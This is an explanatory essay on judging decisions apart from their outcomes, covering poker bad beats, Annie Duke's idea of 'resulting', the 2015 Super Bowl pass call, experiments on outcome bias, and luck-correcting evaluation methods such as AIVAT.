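# Bad Beats and Suckouts: Judging a Decision Apart from Its Outcome

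## What bad beats and suckouts are, and why players are told not to recount them

In poker, a bad beat is a hand lost by a player who was a heavy favourite when the money went in. The same hand is a suckout for the winner, an underdog who caught the cards needed to take the pot. Because players know what the deck contains, they can often work out afterwards how likely each of them was to win. Poker therefore gives unusually clear examples of good decisions that lost and bad ones that won. Players have a custom against recounting such hands, and Annie Duke, a retired professional who now writes about decision-making, has used them to warn against judging any decision by its result.

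### One hand, worked through

Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, begins with two private cards for each player and a round of betting. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with more betting after each step. A player wins the pot by making the best five-card hand from the seven cards available, or by being the only one who hasn't folded. A player who has bet all their chips is "all in". Once two players are all in against each other, they have no decisions left, and the remaining cards determine who wins.

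From that point each player has a definite equity, which is the share of the pot they would win on average, given the cards held and the cards still to come. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose one player holds two aces and another two kings, and each puts in 100 chips before the flop. Forty-eight cards remain, two of them kings, and five will reach the table. The chance that at least one king is among the five is 1 − (43 × 42)/(48 × 47), or about 20%. Some of those deals also bring an ace, which puts the aces back in front, and now and then the kings win with a straight or a flush instead. All told, the aces win about 82% of the time. Leaving aside the rare tie, the bet is worth

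0.82 × 200 − 100 = +64 chips.

The player with the aces either gains 100 chips or loses 100 in this hand, and the 64-chip gain is an average over many such hands. The loss comes about one time in five. Someone who gets into this strong position ten times has an 86% chance of losing at least once.

Spectators find this hard to accept. Duke gives an example from a charity tournament in *Redefining Wrong in Poker, Politics, and Beyond*, an excerpt from her book *Thinking in Bets*. She was dealing the final table and announcing the odds whenever players went all in. She gave one hand a 76% chance of winning, it lost, and a man in the crowd shouted that she had been wrong. She replied that he had just seen part of the 24%. A few hands later an 82% favourite lost, and this time the same man called out that it was the 18%.

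The expected result for the kings is 0.18 × 200 − 100 = −64, but that doesn't mean their owner played badly. Two aces are the only starting hand ahead of two kings, and before any betting the chance that a given opponent holds them is 6 in 1,225, or about half of one per cent. Heavy betting makes aces more likely, but seldom certain. Duke told Big Think in 2009 that good players try to act correctly against the whole range of hands an opponent might hold. The equity a television viewer sees describes the position with every card face up, but the decision should be judged by what the player could know.

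### Where a bad beat begins

Definitions differ on how heavy a favourite the loser must have been. In PokerZone's *Poker Dictionary*, the verb "suck out" applies to any underdog that wins, but the noun "suckout" applies only when the winning hand had a "highly unfavorable" chance. Duke uses "bad beat" for any loss by the player with the mathematical edge, and jokes that by this definition one happens every other hand.

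Michael Wiesenberg, who wrote on draw poker for the magazine Card Player, has a far stricter standard for bad beats. He doesn't count ace-king losing to ace-queen, where the loser was perhaps a 3-to-1 favourite. His example of a bad beat is four tens, made on the flop, losing to a pair of jacks. The opponent needs both remaining jacks, on the turn and the river. With 45 cards unseen, there are 990 possible pairs of cards to come and only one wins, so the odds are 989 to 1. He reckons that in most of what hold'em players call bad beats, the loser was only a 2-to-1 or 3-to-1 favourite. Aces losing to kings, at roughly 4.6 to 1, is a little less likely than those, but still falls far short of his standard.

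Draw poker, in which players hold five private cards and may exchange some of them once, produces wilder reversals. Wiesenberg was better than a 250-to-1 favourite with a full house when he lost to an opponent who drew three cards and made four fives. He fills a column with such stories and ends by insisting that he isn't complaining, because he kept up his usual win rate throughout.

### The custom against telling them

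In *What's Bad About Bad Beat Stories*, an etiquette column in the same magazine, the Rules Guy cut off a reader's letter about a pair of aces in the middle of a word. He explained that the reader had no question and only wanted to report having played perfectly and lost to a ridiculous call. He says strangers find such stories dull and tend to answer with a worse one of their own, and friends who don't play can't follow them. He exempts friends who do play, because they may offer real sympathy or suggest how to have played the hand better.

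Boring the listener is bad manners, but the Rules Guy also objects to bad-beat stories because they hurt the teller. He draws on *Elements of Poker*, by the player and coach Tommy Angelo. Angelo distinguishes resistance to harm, which is good, from resistance to reality, which means wishing things were different and always hurts. The Rules Guy sees the bad-beat story as resistance to reality. It prolongs a pain that would otherwise pass quickly, and a player in pain plays the next hand worse.

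Angelo makes a more modest claim. At the 1992 World Series of Poker he sat down with $4,000 in a game too big for him and within four hours had $400 left, sighing as he lost. The man beside him lost three large pots in one round, the last of them with aces, and showed no reaction. Angelo decided to become like him, which took ten years. Yet he writes that this silence is "not inherently better, or more profitable" than letting the frustration out. He defends it on grounds of fairness: anyone who complains to others owes them a hearing in return, so if he tells no bad-beat stories, he doesn't have to listen to any. Both writers rely only on experience, and they don't quite agree on whether silence wins money.

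Duke learned the reason that matters most for judging decisions from Erik Seidel, one of the most successful tournament players in the world and a friend since her teens. In Books for Men's *A Chat With Annie Duke (Part 1)* (2018), a podcast interview, she recalled telling him a sad story early in her career about a hand that had knocked her out of a tournament. He asked why she was telling him. He said he had bad beats of his own to get over, and if the loss really was bad luck, she could have done nothing to change it. But if she wanted to know whether she had played the hand well, he was "all ears". Duke badly wanted his approval, so she began to look for difficult hands to bring him, whether she had won or lost them. In 2009 she had credited much the same lesson to her brother, the professional player Howard Lederer, who called telling such stories "moaning" and had to repeat himself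 for years before she took it in.

Seidel was still giving the advice decades later. When his student, the writer Maria Konnikova, came to him after a narrow tournament loss, he interrupted her. *No bad beats*, by Herbert Lui, quotes the exchange from her memoir, in which Seidel calls dwelling on bad beats "a really bad mental habit" and says the useful question is whether she played correctly. Konnikova adds in *The Biggest Bluff* that a player who never suffers a bad beat is probably taking too few risks. Favourites sometimes lose, so the only sure way to avoid bad beats is to keep one's chips out of the pot.

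The argument that players can learn nothing from these hands depends on the teller having correctly judged that luck was the whole explanation, but tellers have a motive to get that wrong. Duke herself says in Bloomberg's *Transcript* (2018), a radio interview, that luck is one of the best defences against a bad outcome, and that a player who blames a loss on luck has excused himself from examining it.

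One of Wiesenberg's hands shows how a bad beat can hide a mistake by the loser. Wiesenberg held two pair, queens and threes, and reraised because he judged that most of the hands his two opponents might hold were worse than his. Both were better. One opponent had kings and jacks, and the other, a timid player, had three deuces. Wiesenberg drew one card, caught a third three and won a pot he had been about 10 to 1 against winning. The man with the deuces had held the best hand before the draw and could have told an accurate bad-beat story. But Wiesenberg points out that the man's own play lost him the pot, because a reraise at his first opportunity would have made Wiesenberg fold. The example is consistent with Seidel's rule, since Seidel was always willing to discuss how a hand had been played. It is a reason to reject the blunter advice to simply forget bad beats, because a player who followed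 that advice could miss such a mistake.

### Resulting

"Resulting" began as shorthand among the players around Duke, Seidel and Lederer, who used it to admit that they might like a play only because it had won. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 112*, Duke considers it a more intuitive name for what decision researchers call outcome bias, and does not present it as her own discovery.

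Duke's most careful definition of resulting is in Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), where it means drawing "too tight a relationship" between the quality of an outcome and the quality of the decision behind it. The words "too tight" matter because she concedes that results carry some information. She is willing to judge someone's driving from fifteen car accidents in a year, but she could infer little from one. How much a result reveals also depends on how much luck the activity involves. A chess player who loses can be fairly sure of having made a bad move somewhere, while a poker player may lose a hand after playing it perfectly. Even over a longer stretch, poker results are weak evidence, since Duke says a great player with a good-sized advantage will lose more than 40% of eight-hour sessions.

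She sometimes makes a stronger claim in conversation. When her Bloomberg interviewer said that the quality of a result does not reveal the quality of a decision "at all", she agreed. Her own point about fifteen accidents contradicts this, so the weaker claim is better.

Crossing the two judgements gives four cases. Mark Otto, a retired government statistician, names them in Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026):

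| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the reward arrives before anyone notices the process was flawed, and people repeat what was rewarded. Annie Duke gives an everyday example on her website. She once ran a red light without having an accident or getting a ticket, and she doesn't count it as a good decision.

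The labels fit poker only loosely. Otto's "bad beat" is any good decision that turned out badly, but the man with three deuces took a bad beat after a bad decision. Not every suckout is dumb luck either, because an underdog can be right to call. Suppose a player with a 30% chance of winning must put in 100 chips to compete for a pot that already holds 400. Calling gains an average of 0.30 × 500 − 100 = 50 chips, so it is the right decision even though it will lose seven times in ten. Duke also objects to having only two rows, since most choices fall between right and wrong, and the second-best of several options is hardly a blunder.

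Outside cards, it can be difficult even to judge whether a decision was good. Otto describes American wildlife officials who used a statistical model to set duck-hunting limits. In one dry year, the model prescribed another generous season despite low duck counts. The technical team accepted the prescription, largely to keep regulators and hunters committed to the method. It later learned that none of the regulatory teams had taken the full season on offer. Otto asks whether this was a good decision or a lucky one, and leaves the question open.

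### The pass from the one-yard line

Duke's main example of resulting comes from American football. On 1 February 2015, with 26 seconds left in the Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks trailed the New England Patriots 28–24 and had the ball one yard from the goal line. They had three attempts left to score (second, third and fourth down) and one timeout to stop the clock. A field goal, worth three points, would not have been enough. Nearly everyone expected Seattle's coach, Pete Carroll, to call for a handoff to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league. Carroll called for a pass instead, the Patriots' Malcolm Butler intercepted it, and Seattle lost.

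WAMC's *After the Game* (2015) collected the next day's verdicts, including "the worst play call in Super Bowl history". In *Pete Carroll concedes 'worst result of a call ever'*, Carroll said that the result was the worst ever, but that the call would have been a great one if his team had caught the ball. The psychologist David Myers describes some evidence for this from the same evening in The Conversation's *Worst coaching call ever* (2015). With six seconds left in the first half, Carroll had also gambled on a pass when the announcers wanted a safe field goal. That pass scored, and people called the decision "gutsy".

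The reaction to the call depended heavily on how it turned out, so it doesn't show whether the call was good. Duke has been inconsistent on that question. She called the decision "pretty brilliant" in Nautilus in 2017, but a few months later said on Bloomberg that "we can quibble" over it. The most useful evidence is in Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up*, where Bill Barnwell compiled the results of passes and runs from the opponent's one-yard line.

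| Plays from the one-yard line | Touchdowns | Turnovers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, that season (108) | 61.1% | 0 |
| Runs, that season (223) | 57.8% | 2 |
| Passes, five seasons | 50.1% | 1.9% |
| Runs, five seasons | 54.1% | 1.5% |

The season's touchdown rate on passes drops to 59.5% if it includes three plays on which the quarterback was tackled before he could throw. The season's lack of interceptions, which Carroll's supporters like to cite, is weak evidence. If passes from that spot really lead to turnovers 1.9% of the time, 108 of them will produce none about one time in eight. Over five seasons, runs scored slightly more often than passes and led to slightly fewer turnovers, but the difference in turnover risk is only 0.4 percentage points. Barnwell quotes a model by the analyst Brian Burke in which the interception raised New England's chance of winning from 12% to 99%. Multiplying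 that swing by the extra risk shows that the added danger of a turnover lowered Seattle's chance of winning by about a third of a percentage point. That danger should hardly have affected the choice, even though an interception decided the game.

The argument for passing is that the clock stops after an incomplete pass but keeps running after a failed run. If Lynch had run on second down and failed to score, Seattle would have used its timeout with about 22 seconds left. It would then have had to throw on third down, since another failed run might leave no time to line up again, and the Patriots would have known to expect a pass. An incomplete pass on second down would have left about 20 seconds and the timeout. Seattle could then have run on third down, called the timeout and run again on fourth, while New England had to guard against both the run and the pass throughout. Duke calls the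 pass an "almost free option" on top of the same two runs, which is true compared with a plan to run twice and never throw. But a team that runs, throws and runs again also gets three plays, and Carroll said in AP's *Seattle coach Pete Carroll stands by decision to pass* that the situation required at least one throw. The advantage of throwing first was that the defence would not know whether to expect a run or a pass on third down.

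Barnwell lays out this case fairly but rejects it. He grants that people judge such calls almost entirely by how they end, and that nobody would have questioned a completed pass. But he argues that league averages leave out the two teams involved. That season the Patriots were the worst team in the league at stopping runs in short-yardage situations, and the Seahawks were the second-best at making them. Carroll's reply, in *What went wrong on the Seahawks' final play*, was that New England had sent on its goal-line defenders, the wrong matchup for a run, so he called a pass "to kind of waste that play". Barnwell answers that the Patriots had three cornerbacks on the field against Seattle's three receivers, and that a quarterback who wants to waste a play can throw the ball out of the end zone. He calls the pass a bad decision, though far from the worst a coach has made.

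Other analysts who also set the result aside sided with Carroll. According to Myers, Benjamin Morris of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight calculated that the pass slightly raised Seattle's chance of winning. Morris thought New England's coach, Bill Belichick, had blundered by letting the clock run when a timeout would have saved his team time to answer a touchdown. Barnwell also found that choice baffling. Econlib (2015) mentions a counter-argument from the *Washington Post* that letting the clock run severely limited Carroll's options. Because Belichick won, his choice drew much less attention than Carroll's.

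With aces against kings, the known 82% chance of winning would settle the argument. Here the answer depends on how often Lynch would have scored against that particular defence, which nobody knows. A columnist in the Star Tribune's *That last call* put his chance at about 99%, given one, two or three tries. Over the previous three seasons Lynch had scored on 5 of 12 attempts from one yard out, which would give him about an 80% chance in three tries and 66% in two. But twelve attempts are compatible with a true scoring rate anywhere from about 15% to 72%, and the better call changes from the pass to the run somewhere within that range.

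## How knowing the result changes the judgement of a decision

People reached opposite verdicts on Pete Carroll's two passes, but he called them in different situations, so this doesn't prove that the results caused the verdicts. A proper test keeps the decision the same and changes only the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey of the University of Pennsylvania ran the best-known tests of this kind.

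A result can be a fair clue to what the decision maker knew, and a judge who uses it that way isn't making a mistake. So Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave their judges all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probabilities, and then told them the outcome. If the judges still rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, they were showing outcome bias, which means rating a decision by its outcome even when the outcome adds no information about how well it was made.

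### Operations and roulette wheels

In the first experiment, 20 students read 15 medical cases. One described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success.

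Every student saw both versions of each case, which probably shrank the effect. Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Students overall rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%.

A real doctor may know more than a short paragraph can convey, a problem the third experiment avoided by using gambles for money. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, knowing that a fair roulette wheel determined every chance outcome. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth 0.80 × $300 = $240 on average, though a cautious person could reasonably prefer the certain $200. The man's decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The average gap over four such pairs was 9.9 points.

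Even the result of the option he turned down affected the ratings. When he took the $200, his choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Poker players will recognise this from folding a hand and then seeing the card that would have completed it.

Most of the people Baron and Hershey questioned agreed that outcomes shouldn't count. In the first experiment, seven of the eight students asked said outcomes should not count and one was unsure, but the seven had still shown the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. A later experiment with 29 people used decision ratings only from those who rejected outcomes as a standard, and still found a gap of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. Participants also predicted slightly greater future competence for physicians whose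 patients had done well, although they had been told that other staff carried out the operations. One person who defended this treated luck as a lasting trait, writing that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how probable it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a scenario had ended and asking what probability people who did not know the ending would give to that outcome. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities the uninformed people actually gave.

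Hindsight bias could easily make a decision look worse. A spectator who sees a king fall on the river and now feels it was always likely will think the player with aces was reckless to go all in. Outcome bias can occur even when people judge the odds correctly. Another spectator may accept that the aces were an 82% favourite and still think less of the player for losing. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities to isolate this direct effect of the outcome, and they point out that the two biases can add up in ordinary life.

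Baron and Hershey also tested whether salience, meaning how much an argument stands out, could explain the bias. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, which was already an argument against operating. Someone who then tries to consider the decision afresh may still give that argument too much weight. The researchers asked 41 people to rate how important the arguments for and against each decision were. After good outcomes, people gave more weight to the favourable arguments when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision concerned a cancer test. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. Outcome bias appeared in all of these cases, so salience can be only part of the cause.

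### A larger replication

Twenty students are a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 adults recruited online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier answer. The last column of the table gives d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings).

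| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

These effects are large. The original gaps, for the same case and on the same scale, were 0.90 for the physician and 0.25 for the patient. Aiyer and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, because they changed the design and used a single scenario, which may produce unusually strong effects. They also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the results can't show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision, failure lowers it, or both. Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, meaning participants as a group still leaned towards calling the operation the right choice.

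The replication differs most from the original on what people believe. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, only 44 of 705 participants answered on the "no" side of the scale. Those 44 still rated decisions higher when they led to success, with a d of 0.64, though the group was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others were not breaking a rule they accepted. Some may have answered as they did to defend the rating they had just given, and others may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which any sensible decision has to weigh. "Bias" here means a departure from the standards of decision theory, and the replication gives little reason to think most people share them.

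People may even make decisions based on how they expect to judge them later. In *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), Lewis and Simmons asked 403 people to imagine entering a raffle with 100 numbers and a $200 gift card as the prize. In the scenario, they had paid $10 for ten extra numbers, which raised their average winnings by $20. Some imagined starting with 60 numbers and winning with one of those, while others imagined starting with 30 and losing. The extra numbers didn't affect either result, yet people judged the purchase more favourably when they had won. This comparison is less clean than the roulette one because the winners also started with better chances. In further experiments, Lewis and Simmons found that people would pay more to raise a chance of success from 80% to 90% than from 10% to 20%, although the gain is the same. They think this is because people expect to feel better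 about spending money if they then succeed.

### Coaches, goalscorers and lucky escapes

Professional coaches have stronger reasons to judge correctly than people answering a questionnaire. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, examined what basketball coaches did after very close games, using data from more than 20,000 games in the NBA, the top American league. Whether a team wins or loses by one point is almost no evidence of how good it is. Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that narrow winners and narrow losers had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

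The size of the effect is uncertain. According to *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a release from BYU, the economists' own university, coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which would be a relative increase of about 33%. The release also includes an estimate, from the economists' model, that these hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season.

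A further test used free throws, the unopposed shots a team takes after certain fouls. A coach has almost no influence on how accurately the opponents shoot them, and betting markets can't predict which team will be luckier. When the opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. The effect is tiny, but coaches were responding to something that carried no information about their own players.

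These data record what coaches did, not what they believed. Behavioral Scientist also says that owners readily fire losing coaches, so a coach might change the line-up just to look responsive. In that case the owner would be the one judging by results. The pattern is well established. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) had already found it among professional American football coaches, in a working paper with the same main title. *Replication* (2023), in the Journal of Economic Psychology, found it again in the NBA, in women's and college basketball and in American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

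Soccer has a close equivalent of the suckout. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied shots that hit the goal frame, where a few centimetres determine whether the ball bounces in or out. Of these shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 did not, a scoring rate of about 18%, which is the same chance that kings have against aces. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot, a method they describe in an article for The Conversation, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Sports journalists still rated the scorers much higher, and the scorers got more playing time in their next match.

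A journalist could defend the ratings as a record of what a player contributed, since a lucky goal still counts. That defence doesn't work for playing time, which should depend on how well the player is likely to do next. UTS (2019), the university where Lionel Page worked, adds that a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. Coaches know less about newcomers, so they have good reason to give new information about them more weight, but a ball that goes in off the post provides almost no information about a player.

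The same error can be dangerous with near misses, which are events that could have ended in harm but by chance did not, like Annie Duke's drive through a red light. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. Foam debris regularly struck space shuttles during launch, but missions kept succeeding until one strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students managed a simulated operation day by day, using estimates of possible wheel damage. All the students saw data on past failures, but only one group also read about near misses.

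In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions. The paper's abstract appears in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Lewis and Simmons cite the paper as evidence that the bias affects real decisions about whether to evacuate before a hurricane.

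### When a result is evidence

The main objection to this is that results are evidence, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Baron and Hershey accept this whenever the decision maker's information is hidden. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably start by assuming that somebody decided badly. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

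A loss can be evidence that a player is weak. Suppose that sound players go all in only as 80% favourites, and that weak players do so with a 40% chance of winning. A stranger goes all in and loses, and nobody sees the cards. Sound players lose 20% of the time and weak players 60%, so the loss is three times as probable if the stranger is weak. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying an observer's earlier odds by it gives the new odds. An observer who thought the two kinds of player equally likely should now think the stranger 75% likely to be weak. For one who had good reason to think the stranger nine times as likely to be sound, the odds that the stranger is weak should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance.

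Now suppose that both players turn over their cards before the last five cards are dealt, and the stranger has aces against kings. A sound player holding aces loses 18% of the time, and so does a weak one. The likelihood ratio is 18 to 18, or 1, so the loss should not change an observer's opinion of how the stranger plays, although the observer may learn something from the cards the players turned over.

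The same arithmetic shows why a near miss is weak reassurance. Suppose engineers are unsure whether foam strikes are harmless or destroy one shuttle in a hundred. A safe return after a strike has a probability of 100% under the first hypothesis and 99% under the second, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.01.

The objection has some force against the medical cases. Baron and Hershey found a larger gap when a physician made the decision than when the patient did, as did Aiyer and colleagues, and participants may have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told. When Baron and Hershey later told participants that the physician had no further information and did not perform the surgery, the gaps were smaller. The gap for the heart operation was 3.0 points, compared with 4.2 in an earlier experiment on the same scale, and the gap for a similar liver operation was 2.3,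 compared with 5.7. The groups were small, and the later experiment left out people who thought outcomes should count, so this is only weak evidence that part of the effect was reasonable inference. Hidden information can't explain the ratings of the roulette gambles, because there was nothing more to know about them.

It can also make sense to reward or punish people for results without thinking that the results measure how well they decided. Baron and Hershey note that punishing worse consequences more severely may be a sensible general rule, because a judge usually can't establish what someone knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to negligence. They therefore asked about the quality of thinking, not blame. Under the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, rewards should depend on a result only to the extent that it is likely to reflect performance. Gauriot and Page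 present the extra rewards for goals that go in off the post as violating that principle.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a result that is informative. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose gambles for them. The fellow student first drew from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where red won $20 for each of them and black won nothing, then switched to a deck that was half red and half black for the second draw. In one version both draws won, and in another both lost.

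A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it. If every proportion of red cards was equally likely at the start, the chance of another red is now about two in three, and switching to an even chance is a mistake. After a black card, the chance of red falls to about one in three, and switching is correct. So the student who lost twice had made the better second choice. But many readers treated the first card as evidence about the student. Among the 29 people who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and one became less willing. Among the 29 who read about the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

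## How to score a decision without its luck

The experiments on outcome bias gave people the odds and relied on them to disregard the result, but most failed to. Poker players can often subtract the luck by arithmetic instead. The simplest method requires only the cards on the table and in the players' hands. Stronger methods also require an estimate of what each position was worth. Outside games, where nobody can calculate the odds, people can only follow rules for how to conduct the review.

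### Crediting equity instead of chips

Once two players are all in, only luck decides the hand. The all-in adjustment replaces the chips a player won or lost with the player's equity at that moment. A player with aces against kings scores +64 whether the aces win or lose, and the player with kings scores −64. Over many hands, this gives the same average as counting chips, but with smaller swings.

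The adjustment removes only the luck that comes after the last bet. Suppose the same two players bet nothing before the flop, a king comes on the flop, and only then do they put in their 100 chips each. The player with aces now needs one of the two remaining aces and has about a 9% chance of winning, so the adjustment records a loss of about 82 chips for that player. That king was as lucky as one on the river, but the adjustment doesn't remove its effect because it came before the money went in. The adjustment also doesn't correct hands that end with a fold, or the luck of the original deal, so the player with kings loses 64 chips for running into aces, which few players would have avoided.

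### AIVAT

Researchers who test poker programs need to remove more luck than this, because they can seldom play enough hands. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and players use it as a unit). Professionals consider that margin huge, yet it was barely distinguishable from bad luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) give this example in *AIVAT* to explain why they developed the "action-informed value assessment tool".

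AIVAT can be built up from a single correction. The evaluator starts with an estimate of what each position is worth to the player. After each chance event, the evaluator subtracts the change in estimated value that the event caused. When the aces lose, the shared cards have taken the value from +64 to −100, so the score is

−100 − (−100 − 64) = +64.

When the aces win, the score is 100 − (100 − 64), which is also +64. So far this matches the all-in adjustment, but the evaluator can make the same correction for every card, starting with the deal. Before the deal, two equally good players each win nothing on average. If all the chips go in whenever aces meet kings, the deal is worth 64 chips to the player with aces. Subtracting that as well brings the score for the hand to 0, which is reasonable, since almost anyone would have bet everything with aces. A player who folded them at once would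 win nothing and score −64, ignoring the forced bets.

The corrections average zero in the long run, even if the evaluator's estimates are wrong, because the value before each event must be the average of the estimated values after it, weighted by their known probabilities. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly values a loss with aces at −50 instead of −100. The value before the cards fall becomes 0.82 × 100 + 0.18 × (−50) = 73. A win now scores 100 − (100 − 73) = 73, and a loss scores −100 − (−50 − 73) = 23. The average is 0.82 × 73 + 0.18 × 23 = 64, which is still correct. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT is unbiased in general, so players can't expect to improve their scores by adapting their play to the scoring method.

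A poor estimate adds noise. Correct values gave a score of 64 every time, while the mistaken estimate leaves a gap of 50 between the scores for a win and a loss. That is still much smaller than the gap of 200 in the chips themselves. But an evaluator who valued a win at −100 and a loss at +100 would widen the gap to 400. The average score would still be 64, but estimating it as precisely would take four times as many hands as counting chips.

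AIVAT also corrects for luck in the program's own random choices. Good players have to randomise, because an opponent could exploit someone who always or never bluffed in a given spot. Suppose a program with a worthless hand bluffs one time in five, and the opponent's hand is too weak to call. Bluffing is worth +30 and giving up is worth −10, so the program's strategy is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−10) = −2. The evaluator subtracts 32 if the program bluffs and adds 8 if it gives up. Both corrections bring the value to −2, so the program gets no credit for happening to bluff at the right moment.

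The evaluator can remove more of the luck by averaging the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to have played each of them that way. This works because the opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. Both steps require the exact probabilities with which the program chooses its actions. Nobody has those for a human player, but knowing one side's strategy is enough, so AIVAT works for matches between a program and people.

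Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The standard deviation of the chips won was 26 per hand, or 13 big blinds. An earlier method called MIVAT, which corrects only for chance events, reduced it to 21.3 chips, and AIVAT reduced it to 8.1. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as the uncorrected results would. The researchers achieved this with crude value estimates that didn't distinguish between most card situations.

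AIVAT was also tested on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game invented for research, where the estimates could be made nearly perfect. It removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using only one player's strategy. When one player instead called or raised at random, the estimates fitted the play less well, and the reduction fell to between 48% and 75%.

### Choosing the estimate after seeing the results

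The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds for any value estimate, provided the evaluator chose it without looking at the hands to be scored. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed what can happen when that condition is broken, using 10,000 hands that Pluribus, a program Sandholm helped create, had played against professionals at six-player tables.

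Kim and Sandholm had a computer tune the value estimates to those same hands. When they told it to make the scores as steady as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They then tuned separate estimates for each player and "proved", with overwhelming statistical significance, both that every player had won and that every player had lost. An evaluator who fits the estimates to known results can count whatever happened as good or bad luck. Kim and Sandholm recommend settling on the estimates before seeing the data, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule.

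The original evaluation of Pluribus shows how much that choice can matter. Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, but its AIVAT score was a win of 4.8. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, was 8.8 for the chips and 2.5 for AIVAT. Kim and Sandholm stand by the published result, but a sceptic who saw only the chip loss would need to know that the evaluators had not picked their estimate to turn that loss into a win.

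An estimate chosen honestly can still be too inaccurate to help. One of Kim and Sandholm's models, trained on only 1,000 hands at a time, produced a standard error of 9.9, higher than the error from counting chips. Giving less weight to hands where the model's estimates were less certain reduced the standard error to 7.5. The weighted version would need 43% fewer hands than the unweighted one, but such weighting can introduce some bias.

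### How many hands a language model needs

Researchers have begun to use poker to compare language models, and some of their samples are far too small. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a way of training models for long games, but an appendix also reports how nine existing models did over 100 hands each against Slumbot, a strong poker program. GPT-5-mini won an average of 2.36 big blinds per hand, and the larger GPT-5 lost 0.73. The paper gives no margins of error.

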